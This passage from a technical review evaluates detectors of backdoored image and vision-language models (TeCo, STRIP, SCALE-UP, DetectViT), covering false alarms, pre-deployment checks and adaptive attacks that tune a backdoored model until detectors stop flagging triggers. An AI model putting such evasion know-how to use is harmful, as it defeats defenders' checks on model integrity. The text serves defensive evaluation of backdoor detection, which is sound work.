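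The scoring rules suggest that TeCo can wrongly flag a clean but grainy photograph. If any further noise changes the photograph's label at severity 1, while the other twelve corruptions change it at severity 4, its TeCo score is 1.2, above the suggested threshold of 1. A photograph in such poor condition that every corruption changes its label at severity 1 scores 0 and passes.

SCALE-UP is likely to flag harmless pictures if they are dark. If no pixel value in a night photograph exceeds 23, even multiplying by 11 leaves every value below 255, so the brighter copies keep all their detail and may be easier to recognise than the original. If the model recognised the object in the original, all five copies will probably keep the label, and SCALE-UP will flag the picture.

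STRIP could raise false alarms when the input image has very little content, for example because the lens is fogged. Each blended copy then looks like a faded version of the overlay, which the model may classify confidently. The input would get a low score, which STRIP treats as suspicious, even if the predicted labels differed between copies.

Corruption can also destroy a trigger before the image reaches the model. For example, heavy compression during upload might remove a trigger made of faint noise. The backdoor then stays inactive, so a missed detection does no harm.

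### Checks before deployment

A model owner who has the weights can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and measure whether the detector finds it. This takes some labelled images and enough computing power to retrain the copy for a while. With 200 clean images and 200 trigger inputs, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04, which is precise enough to reveal a failing detector. Training each backdoor more than once is worthwhile because results for the blended trigger differed so much between two research groups.

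A backdoor planted to test a detector may be easier to detect than a real attacker's, so a good result doesn't prove that the detector is safe to rely on, but a bad result is a strong reason to choose another detector. A customer who rents the model can't plant a backdoor in it, but can still run the detector on different kinds of clean images and look for groups with many false alarms.

| Failure | Visible symptom | Test to run before deployment |
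|---|---|---|
| All-to-all attack | Wrong labels vary with the true class | Plant a backdoor that shifts every label by one class and measure AUROC |
| Network on which the scores don't separate | Clean scores look ordinary, but planted trigger inputs score the same or safer | Plant patch, blended and warping triggers in a copy of the same network |
| Trigger that survives every corruption, such as a rotation | TeCo scores near 0 on pictures with wrong labels | Plant a rotation trigger and compare TeCo with SCALE-UP |
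| High false alarm rate on a vision transformer | The detector flags a third or more of clean pictures | Reset the threshold on clean task pictures, then measure the detection rate again |
| Backdoor in the classification head | An embedding check passes pictures with wrong labels | Freeze the encoder, plant a backdoor in the head and run the embedding check |
| Free-text output | The detector treats a change of wording as a change of label | Caption altered clean pictures and count how often the comparison rule flags them |
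| Natural feature as trigger | Errors cluster around one object, background or season | Compare error rates across kinds of scene, using pictures with known labels |
| Noisy, blurred or dark input | False alarms cluster by camera, time of day or upload route | Measure the false alarm rate separately for each kind of damage |

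## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the results so far come from attacks that were not built to evade the detector under test, but a real attacker may know the detector. STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and DetectViT all have public code, so an attacker who controls the training can run the detector on a backdoored model before handing it over, and keep changing the model until the detector flags fewer trigger inputs. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

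Consistency checks are vulnerable to attackers who know the detector because a working backdoor doesn't determine how the model classifies corrupted images. An attacker may be able to change that behaviour and keep the backdoor.

### Three numbers to read together

An evasion has worked if AUROC falls while the attack success rate and clean accuracy stay close to their values in the ordinary attack. AUROC alone isn't enough, because an attempt to evade the detector can destroy the backdoor. The model then treats trigger inputs much like clean ones, so their scores become similar and AUROC falls towards 0.5, although the attack is no longer a threat. The attack success rate shows whether this has happened. Clean accuracy matters because an owner will probably reject a model that does badly on ordinary pictures.

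A rough calculation helps to distinguish an attack that evades the detector from one whose trigger often fails. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.9 against an ordinary attack, and only 30% of trigger inputs activate the backdoor in the evasive version. If those 30% score as before and the rest score like clean images, AUROC will be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Only an AUROC well below 0.62 suggests the attack has become harder to detect.

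### TeCo on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues made three evasive versions of each of three attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10 with a close relative of ResNet-18.

| Attack | Version | TeCo's AUROC | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Ordinary | 0.911 | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| | Evasive A | 0.576 | 73.9% | 51.1% |
| | Evasive B | 0.657 | 37.2% | 79.8% |
| | Evasive C | 0.675 | 30.0% | 85.5% |
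| Low-frequency | Ordinary | 0.939 | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| | Evasive A | 0.859 | 94.4% | 80.2% |
| | Evasive B | 0.922 | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| | Evasive C | 0.867 | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| SSBA | Ordinary | 0.868 | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| | Evasive A | 0.713 | 91.8% | 71.3% |
| | Evasive B | 0.648 | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| | Evasive C | 0.591 | 91.7% | 89.8% |

They conclude that an attacker can avoid TeCo to some degree, but that doing so makes the attack less effective. This fits the BadNets results well. For versions B and C, the rough calculation predicts AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.62 from the failed triggers alone, and the measured values are no lower, so TeCo probably detected the triggers that still worked about as well as before. Version A became harder to detect, with a measured AUROC of 0.576 compared with a predicted 0.80, but the model misclassified almost half of the clean images.

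The conclusion fits SSBA much less well. Version C lowered TeCo's AUROC to 0.591, whereas failed triggers alone would have left it at about 0.84. It also lowered attack success by 5.5 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.9 points, though an owner with no comparable clean model might not notice the loss of accuracy. At its best threshold, TeCo classified 69% of the test pictures correctly, down from 88%. Flagging none of them would have been correct for 53%.

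The low-frequency attack had an intermediate result. Its version C kept 95% attack success and 90% clean accuracy but lowered TeCo's AUROC only to 0.867, so TeCo would still have caught many of its trigger inputs.

### The same SSBA test on other datasets

Liu and colleagues reply that the evasion is unstable. They repeated SSBA version C on two more datasets with the same network, and TeCo's AUROC was 0.910 on GTSRB and 0.914 on CIFAR-100.

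These results are good, but lower than the 0.943 and 0.968 that TeCo scored against the ordinary SSBA attack. TeCo misjudged 11.0% of test images on GTSRB, up from 3.3%, and 8.6% on CIFAR-100, up from 3.2%. On CIFAR-100, it missed 11.5% of trigger inputs, up from 2%.

The reply also leaves out two of the three numbers, the model's accuracy and the attack success rate. The "ACC" column in this test is the detector's accuracy. Without the missing numbers, a reader can't tell how strong the attack was on the new datasets. The test also used only the version of the attack that had worked best on CIFAR-10, while an attacker with a traffic-sign model would adjust the attack to traffic signs. The test shows that one evasion didn't transfer well, which is weaker than showing that evasion is hard on those datasets.

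### Corrupted pictures in the training data

Training on corrupted images is a common way to make classifiers more robust, so a developer could weaken TeCo without meaning to. In the augmentation test mentioned earlier, on GTSRB with MobileViT, Liu and colleagues found that AUROC dropped for all three attacks.

| Attack | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.914 | 0.904 |
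| Blended | 0.924 | 0.904 |
| SSBA | 0.939 | 0.897 |
| Average | 0.926 | 0.902 |

The average detection rate at the best thresholds fell from about 98% to 95%. The reported F1 scores imply that false alarms rose from about 12% to 17% of clean images, which would affect an owner more than the small change in AUROC. This test also lacks figures for attack success and clean accuracy, and covers only one dataset and one network. It suggests that ordinary augmentation does limited harm to TeCo. An attacker who targets TeCo directly can do more harm, as SSBA on CIFAR-10 shows.

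### STRIP and SCALE-UP

Attackers who knew how the detectors worked defeated both of them in the papers that introduced them. Each paper's response to the attack relies on something other than the detector's original score.

Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model on which clean pictures and trigger inputs had similar entropy. The attack succeeded 99.95% of the time, and clean accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. They give no detection rate, but if the two sets of entropy scores overlap completely, a threshold that flags 1% of clean pictures will flag about 1% of trigger inputs.

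They point out that the clean scores look wrong. Every clean picture scored above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, whereas the average on the ordinary backdoored model was 1.11. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and a test on GTSRB showed the same pattern. An owner who checks the scores of clean pictures before deployment could therefore reject the model.

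This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it makes STRIP a test of the model instead of a screen for individual images. If the model fails, the owner can reject it but can't keep using it safely. The check also depends on this attack distorting the scores of clean images. Gao and colleagues did not test an attack that kept those scores looking normal.

Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 against a BadNets patch attack by someone who knew the detector. AUROC fell from 0.971 on the ordinary attack to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. They found that small random noise made the informed attack fail much more often but had little effect on the ordinary one, so they recommend adding noise as a further defence.

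The noise has to be strong enough to stop the attack but weak enough for the model to still recognise clean pictures. Guo and colleagues report that noise with a magnitude of 0.05, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, doesn't significantly affect clean accuracy, but they describe the evasive attack as weak over a range of magnitudes up to 0.3. An owner would need to find a level that meets both requirements. An attacker who knows that noise has been added to SCALE-UP might also adapt to it, and the experiment doesn't test this.

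### Less direct ways to avoid detection

Some tests vary the attack in ways that might make detection harder for any method, without targeting a specific detection score. Gao and colleagues describe their tests of faint, large and multiple triggers as adaptive in this general sense. STRIP detected those triggers well but was less effective against triggers that work only on certain classes.

Another general strategy is to poison fewer training images, which can make trigger inputs less distinct from clean ones. SCALE-UP remained effective in the low-poisoning test described earlier. Guo and colleagues also enlarged the trigger in two patch attacks on Tiny ImageNet, and AUROC stayed above 0.93.

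IBD-PSC also remained effective with fewer poisoned images, although the lowest poisoning rate tested, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, is still 1,000 images. The test gives little evidence of how IBD-PSC would perform against an attacker who knows that the defender will amplify the model's parameters and prepares for it.

### DetectViT: what remained of the attack

Huang and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade one or both of DetectViT's attention scores. They report detection rates instead of AUROC. The table's last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of trigger inputs that fooled the model without being flagged. Clean performance is accuracy for the first two attacks and a caption-quality score for BadVision.

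| Attack | Version | Detection rate | Attack success | Clean performance | Successful and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 83.0 | 0% |
| | Evades one score | 100% | 99.8% | 81.7 | 0% |
| | Evades both | 100% | 100% | 40.7 | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Ordinary | 100% | 99.99% | 61.4 | 0% |
| | Evades one score | 100% | 99.96% | 61.1 | 0% |
| | Evades both | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4 | About 15% |
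| BadVision | Ordinary | 96% | 99% | 85.4 | 3% to 4% |
| | Evades one score | 0% | 35% | 85.2 | 35% |
| | Evades both | 0% | 11% | 83.0 | 11% |

The BadViT attacks failed to evade DetectViT, and the attempt to suppress both scores halved the model's accuracy. On BadCLIP, suppressing one score raised the other, so DetectViT still caught everything by using both.

Detection failed completely in three runs. Huang and colleagues emphasize that attack success also fell sharply in these runs, and they conclude that nobody can suppress both scores without destroying the attack. "Destroying" is too strong, because 35 in 100 trigger inputs fooled the model and escaped detection when the attack was changed to evade one score, compared with 3 or 4 in 100 for the ordinary BadVision attack. The changed attack was much weaker than the ordinary one when DetectViT was not in use, but about ten times as effective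 when it was. Caption quality barely changed.

BadCLIP shows the same reversal. The ordinary attack got none of its trigger inputs past DetectViT, while the version designed to evade both scores got about 15% through without lowering clean accuracy. Only one picture in a thousand belongs to the target class in this test, so 15% is far more than chance would produce.

A low attack success rate offers less protection when the attacker can try again. At a success rate of 35%, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, and none of the attempts is likely to raise an alarm. The failures matter more to an attacker who has only one chance, such as a single walk past a camera.

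The BadVision figures come from 100 trigger inputs, so the 35% has a margin of error of about nine points. A lower threshold might recover some detections, but this can't be judged without an AUROC.

Every version of TrojViT had a 90.8% detection rate and a 100% attack success rate. The backdoor is in the classification head, and the attempted evasion changed nothing in the encoder that DetectViT examines. Because the attack never adapted, the result is better read as a repeat of the ordinary test, although Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that their scores generalise.

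### Why a failed evasion proves little

A failed evasion shows only that one attempt didn't work, not that the detector can't be beaten. Liu and colleagues' claim that evasion ruins the attack would have looked convincing if they had tested only BadNets and not SSBA.

In all these papers, the same people designed the defence and the attack on it. They know the detector well, which helps them attack it, but they have little reason to spend months trying to break their own method. Independent tests have already produced very different results for ordinary attacks, and adaptive attacks involve even more choices that affect the outcome.

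The tests were also small. TeCo was tested against three versions of three attacks on one dataset, and a single version on two others. SCALE-UP was tested against one directly targeted attack on one dataset, and DetectViT against two versions of each of four attacks. TeCo's AUROC against SSBA varied by 0.12 between the three evasive versions, so the most evasive of the three is probably not the most evasive possible. None of these adaptive results includes a range over repeated training runs, which would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

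### What a stronger evaluation would report

A more convincing test would bring in an independent team, give it the detector's code and a stated computing budget, and let it adapt the attack separately to each dataset and network. The report would then include:

- **All three numbers for every run**, next to those for the ordinary attack and for a model without a backdoor. The clean model shows how much accuracy the owner should expect.
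- **Detection at a fixed false alarm rate**, such as 1%, with the threshold set on clean pictures scored by the attacked model. AUROC should accompany it, to show whether another threshold would help.
- **The share of trigger inputs that succeed without being flagged.** This is the attacker's actual yield, and it can rise even when attack success falls.
- **Separate results for triggers that still work**, so that failed triggers don't look like evasion.
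- **The worst result as well as the average**, over several training runs. An attacker can train many models and release the best one.
- **The number of attempts**, including those that failed.

If the defenders answer a successful attack with an extra measure, such as noise or a check of clean scores, the attacking team should test the combined defence too. The evaluation should also count the false alarms and the loss of clean accuracy that the extra measure causes.

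Some of this needs no new experiments. DetectViT's tables contain enough data to estimate how many attacks succeed without being flagged. Liu and colleagues could settle much of the doubt about their GTSRB and CIFAR-100 results by publishing the attack success and clean accuracy of the models they tested.
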